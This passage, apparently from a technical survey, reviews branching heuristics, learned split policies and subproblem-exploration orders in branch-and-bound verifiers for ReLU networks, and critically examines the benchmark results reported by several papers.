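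Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, need a common scale for another reason. They verify systems in which a network repeatedly steers a physical object, such as an aircraft, so their verifier can split the initial state, the state at any later time step, or a neuron in the controller. Their score, which generalises BaBSR, is the size of the gradient of the output bound with respect to each of these quantities. They compared splitting only the initial state with splitting later states as well, stopping both searches at 96 subproblems. On two benchmarks, allowing later splits reduced the volume of the final set of possible states by factors of 1.4 and 1.7, but took 25% and 15% longer. The comparison shows that splitting later states is useful, but it doesn't test the gradient score against other ways of choosing a split.

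## Trial splits and trained policies

A score estimates the effect of a split from numbers the verifier already has. The verifier can instead try the split by fixing the neuron in each phase, bounding the two resulting subproblems, recording the result and undoing the change. Doing this for several neurons lets it compare computed bounds instead of estimates, but each trial takes at least two extra bounding steps. Some researchers have instead trained models to predict the best split, which moves much of the computation to training, before verification begins.

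### Strong branching

Trial splits come from integer programming, which optimises a linear objective over variables that must take whole values. A solver first drops the whole-number requirement and solves the remaining linear program. If a variable comes out at 2.6, the solver can split the problem into one case where the variable is at most 2 and another where it is at least 3. Many variables usually come out fractional, so the solver has to choose which one to split on. Full strong branching bounds both cases for every candidate and picks the candidate whose cases the solver is most likely to discard. The method also works for ReLU networks, because a variable that is either 0 or 1 can encode a neuron's phase. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2021) takes full strong branching as its starting point.

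Testing every candidate split is slow because there are so many. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) worked with an image classifier whose subproblems typically had 1,300 unstable neurons. Trying 140 of them meant solving 280 linear programs, which took about 200 seconds. At that rate, trying all 1,300 would take about half an hour per split, and a proof can need thousands of splits.

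Strong branching also needs a rule for combining the bounds of two subproblems into one score. A common rule is to score a split by its worse half. In the worked example, this rule picks r, whose worse half has the lowest limit on y, and the tree grows to seven nodes instead of five. The score doesn't reflect that a split on p or q would close one half.

### Filtered smart branching

De Palma and colleagues made trial splits practical by filtering the candidates first. Their method, filtered smart branching (FSB), gives every unstable neuron two quickly computed scores. One is a variant of BaBSR's score, and the other is BaBSR's intercept term alone. In each layer, FSB keeps the highest-scoring neuron on each, so a network with four hidden layers has at most eight candidates, however wide the layers are. FSB then bounds both halves of each candidate split with two fast bound-propagation methods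 and keeps the tighter result. It splits the neuron whose worse half has the best bound. The slower, tighter bounding method runs only on the two subproblems this split creates.

The filter happens to prevent the mistake in the worked example. Both scores rank r far below p and q, so r never reaches the shortlist, and FSB builds a five-node tree. The filter would also exclude a neuron like r in a network where splitting it was the right choice.

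The variant of BaBSR's score replaces a maximum in the formula with a minimum. De Palma and colleagues say this favours splits that improve both halves, but the formula does not seem to do that. For the neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 + 0.5) from the previous section, the estimated improvements are 1.25 in the inactive half and 0.75 in the active half. BaBSR's score is the smaller of these, 0.75, and the variant's is the larger, 1.25. With the signs as printed, the variant therefore scores a split by its better half. FSB favours balanced splits because its trial step compares splits by their worse halves.

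De Palma and colleagues tested the parts of the method separately on three CIFAR-10 image classifiers, with a one-hour limit per query. All versions used the same bounding method on one GPU and differed only in how they chose splits. The table gives averages, and its third row is a learned method described below.

| Rule | Subproblems, Base | Subproblems, Wide | Subproblems, Deep | Time, Base | Time, Wide | Time, Deep |
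|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR's score | 146,700 | 67,496 | 15,443 | 823 s | 524 s | 234 s |
| Modified score, no trials | 125,989 | 38,477 | 13,573 | 704 s | 300 s | 256 s |
| Graph network | 92,904 | 25,337 | 3,959 | 634 s | 275 s | 88 s |
| FSB | 85,434 | 20,324 | 1,702 | 546 s | 247 s | 32 s |

Adding trials to the modified score reduced the number of subproblems by 32% on the Base network, 47% on the Wide one and 87% on the Deep one (second and fourth rows). Without trials, the modified score was slower than BaBSR on the Deep network even though its tree was smaller, because it tended to pick neurons in early layers, whose splits force the verifier to recompute more bounds. The share of queries that timed out fell from 20% with BaBSR to 12% with FSB on the Base network, from 11% to 6% on the Wide one and from 4% to zero on the Deep one.

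Two features of the experiment favour FSB. Lu and Kumar had constructed the queries by adjusting the size of the allowed pixel change until they were suitably difficult for BaBSR, so the set contains many queries on which BaBSR does badly. The main bounding method ran a hundred iterations per subproblem, so the trial splits took negligible time by comparison. A verifier with a faster bounding step spends a larger share of its time on trials. FSB nevertheless became the leading heuristic in α,β-CROWN.

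### Looking two splits ahead

Davis and colleagues treat FSB as a special case of lookahead, a term from SAT solving. FSB looks one split ahead at every node. Their algorithm looks two splits ahead, but only near the root, where a bad choice forces the verifier to repeat work in every subproblem below it. Further down, the verifier uses its usual heuristic.

The algorithm first selects a few candidate neurons with a score that is quick to compute. Marabou takes ten by a polarity-like measure, and α,β-CROWN takes fifteen by BaBSR score. For each candidate, the verifier saves its state, fixes the neuron in one phase and propagates bounds. Inside that subproblem, it picks a second neuron with a base heuristic, such as BaBSR, and tries both of its phases. It records the progress made at each resulting leaf, restores its state and repeats the procedure for the candidate's other phase. Each candidate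 requires six bound propagations, two for the first split and four for the second, so ten candidates require sixty. Marabou uses lookahead on the top five levels of the tree, which takes 31 decisions and 1,860 propagations if no subproblem closes early.

The preselection formula in the paper looks wrong. It scores a neuron with bounds l < 0 < u by max(u/l, l/u) and keeps the neurons with the highest scores, which are supposed to be those whose phase is most undecided. But both ratios are negative, so a neuron with bounds [−2, 2] scores −1 while one with bounds [−1, 4] scores −0.25. The formula therefore ranks the lopsided neuron higher, and the implementation presumably differs from it.

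To measure progress in Marabou, the algorithm counts how many unstable neurons get a fixed phase. If a split fixes a neurons in one half and b in the other, its score is

ab/(a + b + 1).

A split that fixes nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 9/11, or about 0.8, while a split that fixes five in each half scores 25/11, or about 2.3. The score is below the smaller of the two counts unless that count is zero, so a high count in one half cannot make up for a low count in the other. With two levels, the verifier applies the formula to each pair of leaves and then to the two results. It then splits on the neuron with the highest final score.

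This measure does not include the output bound, which is a disadvantage in the worked example. No single split there fixes the phase of a second neuron. After two splits, the third neuron is fixed in exactly one leaf on each side, whichever neurons the verifier chose. All three candidates therefore tie, although splitting on p or q leads to a smaller tree than splitting on r.

In α,β-CROWN the score comes from bounds instead. A candidate gets an immediate score S₀, which can combine the width of the neuron's bounds, their distance from zero and the neuron's estimated influence on the output. Its final score is

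S₀ + λ·S⁺S⁻/(S⁺ + S⁻ + 1),

where S⁺ and S⁻ are the scores of the two halves and λ is a discount factor, which Davis and colleagues set to 0.5. The second term is the balance formula again, so progress one level down counts for half as much as the same immediate progress.

### Lemmas from rejected splits

A trial can be useful even if the verifier then splits a different neuron. Every possible counterexample lies in one half of the trial split or the other, so a bound that holds in both halves holds in the whole subproblem. For each neuron, the verifier takes the smaller of the two lower bounds and the larger of the two upper bounds:

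l_new = min(l_inactive, l_active)
u_new = max(u_inactive, u_active)

If l_new ≥ 0, the neuron must be active, and if u_new ≤ 0, it must be inactive. The verifier can keep this implied phase as a lemma for the current subproblem and all subproblems below it. After trying several candidates, it keeps the tightest merged bounds, since each is valid by itself.

Suppose the worked example had a second hidden layer containing a neuron with input p + q − 2.8. At the root, the relaxation gives p + q ≤ 3, so the neuron's upper bound is 0.2 and it is unstable. A trial split on r gives p + q ≤ 2.67 in both halves. The merged upper bound is −0.13, so the neuron is inactive everywhere, and the verifier never has to split it, even if it then splits p instead of r.

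Merging can finish a proof. In the original example, after trying p and then q, every leaf limits y to at most 2.1, below the required 2.5. A verifier that also merges the limits on y therefore proves UNSAT without making a real split. However, it bounds six trial subproblems, while the ordinary tree has only four below the root.

Davis and colleagues use these lemmas in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, where they say that fixing phases this way would be unsound because α,β-CROWN's bounds can become looser when the bounds on earlier neurons become tighter. This can happen with the basic CROWN method, which uses h ≥ z as the lower line of a ReLU if u ≥ −l, and h ≥ 0 otherwise. For a neuron with bounds [−2, 3], it uses h ≥ z, so a later neuron that computes h − z has a lower bound of 0. If a split tightens the bounds to [−2, 1.9], the method switches to h ≥ 0, and the lower bound on h − z drops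 to −1.9.

The looser bound is still valid, though, so it can make a lemma in α,β-CROWN useless but not false. Merging requires only that each half's bounds contain all true behaviours in that half, and CROWN's bounds do. The merged bounds may be looser than the ones the verifier had before, but the verifier can keep the old bound whenever it is tighter, because every true behaviour satisfies both.

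The paper's proof sketch swaps the minimum and the maximum, and following it would be unsound. After a trial split on p, the two upper limits on y are 2.0 and 3.1. The smaller one is not valid for the whole square, because y reaches 2.1 at (1, 1). The theorem and the algorithm use the minimum and maximum correctly.

### Lookahead in Marabou

Davis and colleagues ran Marabou with two base heuristics, BaBSR and pseudo-impact, each with and without lookahead. They gave each query four processor cores and 30 minutes. The NAP queries are about regions defined by neural activation patterns, the NN4Sys queries come from networks used in computer systems, and the four MNIST networks classify digits.

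| Benchmark | Queries | Solved, BaBSR | With lookahead | Solved, pseudo-impact | With lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAP | 235 | 30 | 47 | 19 | 24 |
| NN4Sys | 120 | 80 | 80 | 82 | 94 |
| MNIST 20×20 | 500 | 183 | 192 | 130 | 141 |
| MNIST 2×256 | 500 | 370 | 369 | 405 | 407 |
| MNIST 4×256 | 500 | 281 | 286 | 298 | 295 |
| MNIST 6×256 | 500 | 248 | 254 | 240 | 240 |

The abstract's gain of up to 57% is the increase from 30 to 47 queries solved on NAP. Over all 2,355 queries, lookahead increased the number solved from 1,192 to 1,228 with BaBSR and from 1,174 to 1,201 with pseudo-impact, or by 2% to 3%. On two of the digit networks, one of the combinations solved slightly fewer queries than the heuristic alone. The paper averages times over solved queries only, so solving additional hard queries can raise the average. On NN4Sys with pseudo-impact, for example, the average rose from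 150 to 238 seconds while the number solved rose by 12.

Lookahead takes a largely fixed amount of time near the root, so it slows easy queries but can speed up hard ones. One easy NAP query took 0.22 seconds without lookahead and 2.48 seconds with it, including 2.17 seconds for the trials. One hard NN4Sys query took 538 seconds without it and 66 seconds with it, including 7 seconds for the trials. These two queries were selected as examples, so they don't show how often each outcome occurs. A verifier could avoid most of the slowdown on easy queries by starting lookahead only after a few seconds of ordinary search.

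The ablation study is hard to interpret because its labels conflict with the description of the method. The paper labels the configurations by depth and number of candidates, and the one with depth 5 and ten candidates reproduces the main result exactly. But the main experiment had a depth of 2 and used lookahead on the top five levels, so "depth" in the labels probably means the number of levels with lookahead. If so, using lookahead on 1, 4, 6 or 8 levels solved 36 NAP queries, while 5 levels solved 47 and 10 levels solved 45. There is no obvious reason for five levels to do so much better than four or six, so the main NAP result may depend on a lucky setting. Even the weaker configurations solved more queries than BaBSR, which solved 30.

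In the study, removing the lemmas did not change the number of queries solved on NAP. On NN4Sys, 80 queries were solved with or without them, but removing them raised the average time from 115 to 148 seconds. BaBSR without lookahead took 127 seconds, so lookahead saved time on this benchmark only because of the lemmas.

### Lookahead in α,β-CROWN

In α,β-CROWN, the baseline is FSB, which already looks one split ahead. The verifier used lookahead for the first five rounds of branch and bound, then FSB. The table covers only UNSAT queries that needed branch and bound, because α,β-CROWN settles many others with an attack or a single bounding step.

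| Network | Solved, FSB | Solved, lookahead | Mean time, FSB | Mean time, lookahead | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 90 | 90 | 23.3 s | 19.6 s | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 19 | 20 | 69.5 s | 64.3 s | 7.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 32 | 32 | 19.1 s | 15.1 s | 21.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47 | 47 | 19.8 s | 16.5 s | 16.3% |
| CNN-A-Adv (MNIST) | 107 | 107 | 14.8 s | 11.5 s | 21.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 116 | 117 | 26.1 s | 22.7 s | 12.9% |

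The reductions in the last column are calculated from the mean times. Davis and colleagues report speedups between 15.4% and 24.3%, which match the times only for CIFAR-100. Some values seem to be in the wrong rows. The paper gives 21.9% for CNN-B-Adv and 16.3% for CNN-A-Adv, but the times imply the reverse. On ResNet and TinyImageNet, the extra query that only lookahead solved may also have raised lookahead's mean time, so comparing only the queries that both methods solved could show a larger reduction than the table does. Either way, the improvement in time is moderate and consistent, and lookahead solves two more queries out of more than 400.

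Most of the benefit of lookahead seems to come from the first few decisions. On CNN-A-Adv, a single round of lookahead reduced the mean time from 14.8 to 11.9 seconds and five rounds reduced it to 11.5, but with ten rounds it rose to 13.7. The experiment doesn't show that looking two splits ahead caused the improvement, because lookahead also tried more candidates than FSB normally does and scored them with a different formula. A version with fifteen candidates, the new formula and a depth of one would have separated the effect of depth from the other two changes.

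### A graph network trained on strong branching

A trained policy replaces the trials with a prediction. Like any branching heuristic, it only determines which split comes next, so a poor prediction slows verification but cannot cause a wrong answer.

Lu and Kumar trained a graph neural network to imitate strong branching. Such a network stores a list of numbers for each node of a graph and repeatedly updates each list from its neighbours' lists. Here the graph is the network under verification, with a node for each input, hidden neuron and output, and the original weights on the connections. The description of a hidden neuron includes its bounds, its bias, the intercept of its chord and its values in the linear program's solution. The updates run forwards and then backwards through the layers, twice. The forward pass carries information about how loose the relaxation is, and the backward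 pass about how a split would affect later layers. A small function then scores each unstable neuron, and the verifier splits the one with the highest score. Neurons of the same kind share update functions, so the trained model can run on networks of other sizes.

The training signal is the average improvement that strong branching finds. Let L < 0 be the lower bound on f in the current subproblem, where f must stay positive, and let L₁ and L₂ be the bounds in its two halves. The value of a split is

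m = (min(L₁, 0) + min(L₂, 0) − 2L)/(−2L).

The target m is 0 if neither bound improves and 1 if the split closes both halves. Improving a bound beyond zero does not raise m, since that half is already closed. In the worked example f = 2.5 − y, so L = −0.6, and m is 0.50 for p, 0.58 for q and 0.64 for r. Even a policy that imitated this target perfectly would therefore split r and need seven nodes.

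Many neurons have nearly the same value, so learning to rank them exactly would be wasted effort. Lu and Kumar therefore sorted the candidates of each subproblem into ten classes and penalised the model only when it ranked a neuron from a lower class above, or too close to, one from a higher class. As a safeguard, the verifier uses BaBSR's choice instead if the model's split has m below 0.2. Without this fallback, the model would probably repeat its mistake in both halves, because its inputs there would be almost the same as in the original subproblem. An optional online version also adjusts the model slightly each time the verifier falls back on BaBSR.

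The training set contained 17,958 samples from 430 queries on the Base network. Each sample took about 200 seconds to generate, so the full set required roughly 1,000 hours of computation. Training took less than seven hours, with at most 60 passes through the data at under 400 seconds each.

The 2019 tests used 1,666 other queries on the same network, with the same linear-programming bounds for every method. Compared with BaBSR, the graph network cut the average time from 545 to 273 seconds on easy queries, from 1,370 to 592 on medium ones, and from 3,128 to 1,577 on hard ones. The average number of branches fell by 51% to 60%. Online adjustment further reduced the average time on hard queries, to 1,369 seconds. Over the whole test set, the version without online adjustment saved about 390 hours. This is well below the time needed to generate its training data, so the approach saves time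 overall only for someone with many more queries.

The model also worked on larger networks without further training. On a wider network, it reduced the average time from 4,137 to 2,368 seconds and the number of branches from 843 to 387. On a deeper one, the average time fell from 4,016 to 2,309 seconds. Lu and Kumar had selected the 300 queries for the wide network so that BaBSR solved all of them within the two-hour limit. The graph network timed out on 12.7% of them, so it was much worse than BaBSR on some queries despite its better average.

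This transfer has limits. All three networks classified the same kind of image, had similar robust training and used the same bounding method. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the linear programs with their own GPU-based bounds, they retrained the branching model before including it in their comparison. In that comparison, FSB, which needs no training, was faster on all three networks and built smaller trees. Bounding was now fast enough to try out a few splits, so there was much less reason to imitate strong branching.

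### Reinforcement learning on related queries

Swisa and Katz address the case where a user has many queries about the same network, which makes training easier to justify. Their agent learns from complete searches, whereas Lu and Kumar's model learns from the immediate effect of single splits. In principle, their agent can therefore learn to prefer a split that looks worse at first but leads to a smaller tree, as p does compared with r in the worked example.

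At each node, the agent receives a description of every ReLU, consisting of its bounds, its phase if known, its polarity, its BaBSR score and its error at the relaxed solution. It also receives the depth of the node, the number of splits so far and the number of neurons without a fixed phase. Its action is to choose a neuron and the phase to try first. The agent estimates a value Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s. After each step it moves this estimate towards

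r + γ·Q′(s′, a*),

where r is the reward for the step (not the neuron of the worked example), s′ is the next state and γ is a discount factor. The action a* is the one with the highest estimate in s′, and Q′ is a second copy of the estimator. If a single copy both chose and valued the next action, it would tend to overestimate, because the maximum favours actions whose estimates are too high by chance.

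An agent that starts from random splits would spend most of its training in enormous search trees. Swisa and Katz therefore give it demonstrations, recorded searches in which an expert made the choices. A second training term penalises the agent unless it scores the demonstrated action higher than all others by some margin. The agent begins by imitating the expert and then improves through its own searches. The reward does not explicitly include running time, but Swisa and Katz suggest adding it.

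They built the agent into Marabou and tested it on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, counting each timeout as one hour. The safety queries test fixed properties of the networks' advice, and the robustness queries test whether slight shifts in the inputs can change it.

| Heuristic | Safety: solved of 170 | Mean time | Mean iterations | Robustness: solved of 2,970 | Mean time | Mean iterations |
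|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained agent | 147 | 693 s | 838,987 | 2,848 | 328 s | 235,691 |
| Polarity | 143 | 771 s | 795,487 | 2,826 | 349 s | 222,904 |
| BaBSR | 145 | 776 s | 779,218 | 2,794 | 377 s | 265,503 |
| Pseudo-impact | 107 | 1,347 s | 1,183,587 | 2,407 | 750 s | 732,681 |

The agent was 5.9% to 56.2% faster than the fixed heuristics. The largest gain was over pseudo-impact, which did badly on these networks. Compared with the best fixed heuristic in each set, the agent was 10% faster on the safety queries and 6% faster on the robustness queries. It solved two more safety queries than BaBSR and 22 more robustness queries than polarity. It performed about as well as the strongest fixed heuristic on easy queries and better on harder ones.

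The source of the savings is unclear. The abstract reports a reduction in iterations, but the agent averaged 5% to 6% more iterations than polarity on both sets, and more than BaBSR on the safety queries. These averages include runs stopped at the one-hour limit, so they do not directly measure the size of a completed tree. The results are better evidence that the agent reduces running time than that it makes searches smaller.

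Training an agent took about two hours. Compared with polarity, the agent saved an average of 79 seconds per safety query and 21 seconds per robustness query, so it would take about 90 safety queries or 350 robustness queries to make up the training time. A developer who checks one network under many conditions could realistically run that many, but training an agent for a single query would take more time than it saves.

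Swisa and Katz tested only ACAS Xu networks, which are all the same size, and left transfer to other sizes and architectures for future work. Their design makes transfer difficult because the agent chooses from a list of specific neurons and phases. Lu and Kumar's graph network avoids this restriction by applying the same functions to every neuron.

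## The order in which open subproblems are examined

A branching heuristic selects which neuron to split within a subproblem. The verifier usually has many open subproblems, so it also has to select which to examine next. A better choice of subproblem can uncover a counterexample much sooner, but unlike a better choice of neuron, it usually can't shorten an UNSAT proof.

### Why the order matters for SAT queries

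If the choice of neuron depends only on the phases already fixed in the subproblem, and the verifier carries no information between branches, then each subproblem has the same bound and the same two halves whenever the verifier reaches it. An UNSAT proof has to refute every leaf, so the verifier examines the same subproblems in any order. Order can matter when a counterexample exists, because the search can stop at the first one it finds.

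Pseudo-impact is a moving average over earlier parts of the search, so the order in which subproblems are examined influences later splits. A verifier that learns clauses from refuted subproblems also carries information between branches, so the order can matter for UNSAT queries too.

The three standard orders are depth-first, which takes the newest open subproblem; breadth-first, which takes the oldest; and worst-bound-first, which takes the one whose limit exceeds the threshold by the most.

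In the worked example, suppose the verifier splits r first, leaving both halves open. It then splits p where r is inactive and q where r is active. If the query is whether y can reach 2.5, this tree has seven nodes and every order visits all of them. If the threshold is 2.05 instead, the answer is SAT, because y is 2.1 at (1, 1). All counterexamples lie in the half where r is active. The other half has a limit of 2.67, so the verifier can't discard it immediately.

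A verifier that tests the relaxed optimum would find (1, 1) at the root and never split. To show the effect of the order, we therefore assume that the verifier accepts a counterexample only when every neuron in the subproblem has a fixed phase, as in the basic algorithm in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). It then finds the counterexample in the subproblem where r and q are both active, because p must be active there too. The table shows how many nodes the verifier has bounded by that point, depending on which half of the split on r it examines first. At later splits, it always examines the active half first.

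| Order | Inactive half first | Active half first |
|---|---|---|
| Depth-first | 6 | 3 |
| Breadth-first | 6 | 4 |
| Worst-bound-first | 4 | 4 |

Depth-first search finishes one half before examining the other, which works best if the first half contains the counterexample. If it doesn't, the verifier has to refute that whole half before moving to the other. Worst-bound-first search computes bounds for both halves and then examines the active one, because its bound of 2.77 is the worse of the two.

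A search can also use training data to choose which subproblems to examine first. *Sensitive Samples Revisited* (2021) describes a search that fixes every ReLU in the phase it usually takes on the training data, then runs a solver to look for a solution. If there is none, the search frees one neuron at a time, starting with those whose phase is least predictable, and runs the solver again. In the worst case, it still covers every combination of phases.

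### Memory and batches

Depth-first search needs little memory. At depth 20 it has at most 20 other subproblems waiting, one for each split on the current path, while breadth-first search may have to store about a million. Worst-bound-first search can need almost as much memory as breadth-first search if the bounds improve slowly.

When the verifier splits inputs, depth-first search may also spend all its time on one small box, because the verifier can halve an input range indefinitely. *Branching in B&P algorithms for continuous CSPs* (Jermann, Revol and Solnon, 2025), a set of slides on solving continuous constraint problems, lists convergence and diversity as advantages of breadth-first search and memory use as its disadvantage.

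Strict depth-first search produces only two new subproblems at a time, which would leave most of a GPU idle, so GPU-based verifiers take a large batch from the list of open subproblems. The order makes no difference if the whole list fits into one batch, but it matters when there are many more open subproblems than the GPU can bound at once.

According to *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks of ReLU Networks* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2022), verifiers typically split the subproblem with the worst bound first. Splits tend to tighten bounds, so the worst bounds usually belong to subproblems near the root, and the tree becomes wide and shallow. A tree of this shape is poorly suited to finding counterexamples, which are certain to appear only once all ReLU phases are fixed.

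BaB-Attack uses beam search to search deep in the tree while keeping the GPU busy. From each selected subproblem, it fixes the next D neurons in all 2^D combinations, bounds the results in one batch and discards the refuted ones. It then samples K of the rest, favoring those with worse bounds, and repeats the process. An integer-programming solver searches the selected subproblems for a counterexample. Because the beam drops subproblems it hasn't refuted, BaB-Attack can prove UNSAT only if it later returns to them, which, according to the paper, would probably take too much time and memory on large networks.

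### ABONN

ABONN, which Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2025) presented in *Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification*, scores each open subproblem by how likely it is to contain a counterexample:

score = λ · depth/K + (1 − λ) · b/b_min

Here K is the number of ReLUs in the network and b is the lower bound on f, which is negative for an open subproblem. The value b_min is presumably the lowest bound so far, since the score is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. The score rises with depth because, after many splits, less of a negative bound can be due to relaxation error. A refuted subproblem scores −∞, and one with a confirmed counterexample scores +∞. With the default λ = 0.5, the correct half of the example (r active) scores 0.51 and the other half (r inactive) scores 0.46.

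The search uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs that balances promising branches against neglected ones. It starts at the root and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest value of

R + c·√(2 ln n / m),

where R is the best score found below that child, n is the number of nodes in the parent's subtree and m is the number in the child's. At a node without children, it splits, bounds both halves and passes the better score back up to the root. The square root is a bonus for neglected branches. If one half of the root has been split once and the other not at all, their bonuses are 0.21 and 0.36 at the default c = 0.2, so the untouched half can overtake the other despite a somewhat lower score.

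Fukuda and colleagues tested ABONN on 552 image-classification queries with a limit of 1,000 seconds on an eight-core processor. One baseline was a breadth-first verifier with the same bounding method and neuron scores, so comparing it with ABONN isolates the effect of the order. The other was α,β-CROWN, which had to run without the GPU it was designed for. On three CIFAR-10 networks, ABONN solved 248 of 336 queries, the breadth-first verifier 76 and α,β-CROWN 110. On two digit-classification networks, ABONN solved 149 of 216, slightly fewer than the breadth-first verifier's 154. The abstract gives a maximum speedup of 24.7 on CIFAR-10, while the results section gives speedups of around 20 to 80.

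For two of the networks, Fukuda and colleagues also reported results for SAT and UNSAT queries separately. ABONN was faster than the breadth-first verifier on SAT queries for both networks. On UNSAT queries, it matched the breadth-first verifier on the smaller digit network, as expected, but was faster on the Deep CIFAR-10 network. Fukuda and colleagues suspect that the new order led the neuron heuristic to better splits. In their pseudocode, however, the heuristic uses only the phases fixed so far, so the order couldn't change the tree. Either the implementation keeps more information than the pseudocode shows, or the difference has another cause.

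### Oliva

Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, kept ABONN's score and replaced the exploration rule. Their tool, Oliva, has two variants. The greedy one always moves to the child with the higher score, so it ends up at the highest-scoring open subproblem in the whole tree. The other borrows from simulated annealing, an optimisation method that accepts many bad moves at first and fewer later. At each step it picks a child at random with probability

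exp(−(difference between the two scores)/T),

and otherwise takes the better one. The temperature T starts at 1 and falls by 1% per iteration. For the two halves of the example, the chance of entering the worse one is 48% at the start and still about 19% after 300 iterations. An iteration adds two nodes, and more than half of the trees in the paper's benchmark had between 50 and 1,000 nodes, so many searches would end while the choice is still largely random.

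The benchmark has 690 queries. Zhang and colleagues adjusted the size of the allowed pixel change until the breadth-first baseline needed at least one split, which excludes queries that a single bounding step can settle. The table shows the number solved within 1,000 seconds, again without a GPU.

| Network | Queries | Breadth-first | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | Oliva, greedy | Oliva, annealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
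| MNIST 2×256 | 100 | 96 | 87 | 99 | 95 | 99 |
| MNIST 4×256 | 78 | 65 | 44 | 54 | 67 | 53 |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 173 | 42 | 58 | 70 | 154 | 159 |
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 143 | 33 | 55 | 55 | 92 | 87 |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 196 | 40 | 63 | 65 | 131 | 112 |

The 80-fold speedup cited in the abstract is Oliva's largest over the breadth-first baseline on any single query. The median speedup is 2.2 for both variants, and close to 1 on the digit networks. In the worst case, greedy Oliva took 50 times as long as the baseline.

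Oliva's advantage comes from SAT queries. When both Oliva's greedy variant and the baseline found a counterexample, the greedy variant's median speedup was about 2.5 times on the Base network and 3 times on the Deep one. On UNSAT queries, Oliva and the baseline took about the same time. The 271 queries that only greedy Oliva solved should therefore be almost all SAT.

The score's advantage over worst-bound-first order is less clear. The formula divides depth by the total number of ReLUs, so on the Wide network, which has 6,244, forty splits add only 0.003 to the score. With λ = 0, greedy Oliva is exactly worst-bound-first search. When Zhang and colleagues varied λ from 0 to 1 on 25 queries, the average speedup over breadth-first search ranged from 3.39 to 4.69, with the peak at λ = 0.5. Worst-bound-first order alone therefore averaged a speedup of at least 3.39, and 25 queries are too few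 to show much about whether the depth term improves on that.

The annealing variant did better overall than ABONN in a comparison on 34 SAT queries, especially on those that took more than 300 seconds. But annealing had several runs with different random seeds, while ABONN, which is deterministic, had one. On one query, ABONN still found nothing when run past the time limit.

### Skipping subproblems along a path

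Ren and colleagues' method, BMiner, reduces the work on UNSAT queries too, because it skips subproblems instead of reordering them. As a verifier moves down a path, the bound usually improves until a subproblem can be refuted, at a depth called the path's verdict boundary. An ordinary verifier bounds every node on the way there, while BMiner fixes several neurons at once and looks for the boundary directly.

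The simpler version tests depths that double (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) until it refutes a subproblem, then finds the boundary by binary search. The gradient-based version extrapolates from the bounds. If the root has a bound of −10 and the node at depth 4 has −6, the bound has improved by 1 per split, so BMiner next tests depth 10, where the bound would reach 0. After finding the boundary, BMiner adds to the list the unexplored half of each split on the path.

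A binary tree with L leaves has 2L − 1 nodes, and the verifier still has to refute every leaf, so for a given tree it can skip at most L − 1 nodes, just under half. In practice the tree may also change, because BMiner chooses the neurons to split at the skipped nodes from scores computed higher up, without computing new bounds in between.

The search assumes that bounds improve with every split, which isn't always true in α,β-CROWN. Ren and colleagues found that bounds improved at every split on at least 97% of paths in four of the five networks they measured, but on only 72% in the larger digit network. An exception can waste time but can't cause a false proof, because BMiner discards a subproblem only if its own bound refutes it.

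On 500 queries, again without a GPU, the doubling version reduced α,β-CROWN's average time by about 4% and the gradient-based version reduced it by 17% to 29%, depending on the network. The largest reduction was 44.7%, and in the worst case verification took 16.7% longer. Most of the benefit came from long paths. In one search, on paths with a boundary between depths 16 and 40, the gradient-based version took an average of 6.3 bounding steps, compared with 11.2 for the doubling version.

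The same experiment included Oliva. The table adds up the results for all five networks.

| Tool | UNSAT proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Oliva | 284 | 44 |
| α,β-CROWN | 364 | 7 |
| BMiner, doubling | 366 | 8 |
| BMiner, gradient-based | 373 | 12 |

Oliva found by far the most counterexamples but solved the fewest queries overall, because most of the solved queries were UNSAT and it solved fewer of those. This is probably due to its bounding method, which differs from α,β-CROWN's, rather than the order in which it examines subproblems. Ren and colleagues left the order of paths and the use of GPUs for future work. Moving to a GPU may reduce the benefit of extrapolation, since each extrapolation must wait for the previous bound, whereas a GPU could bound all the nodes on a path at once.

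### When an attack runs first

In the worked example, testing a single point at the root made the order irrelevant. Practical verifiers test much more extensively. The verifier in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (2022) builds on a tool from the 2021 competition and repeatedly runs a gradient-based attack with different settings on every query. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) describes a verifier that starts a new search for a counterexample in every unresolved subproblem. The order can help only with SAT queries for which these attacks find no counterexample.

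Neither Fukuda and colleagues nor the Oliva paper reports an experiment in which the breadth-first baseline and the new method both start with the same strong attack, which would measure how much the new order helps after such an attack. The closest evidence comes from the Oliva experiments, where NeuralSAT tried a random attack first and still solved only 70 queries on the Base network, against at least 154 for Oliva. But a random attack is weaker than a gradient-based one, and NeuralSAT also ran without a GPU. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, Oliva found at least 37 counterexamples that α,β-CROWN missed, but the paper doesn't say whether α,β-CROWN ran its attack.

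BaB-Attack provides better evidence that some gain remains after strong attacks have failed, because it was tested on queries that had already resisted them. According to Zhang's slides, *A Branch and Bound Framework for Stronger Adversarial Attacks*, the attacks included a gradient attack with 1,000 steps and 500 restarts, and no verifier had proved the queries UNSAT. BaB-Attack found counterexamples for some of them and was about ten times as fast as an integer-programming solver. Its developers have since added it to α,β-CROWN.

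## Deduction inside a subproblem

Every split adds a constraint to the subproblem. The bounding step can use this constraint to lower the upper bound on the output, perhaps far enough to refute the subproblem. It can also use the constraint to tighten the bounds of other neurons, perhaps far enough to show that some of them have only one possible phase and need no split. How much these bounds tighten depends on the bounding method.

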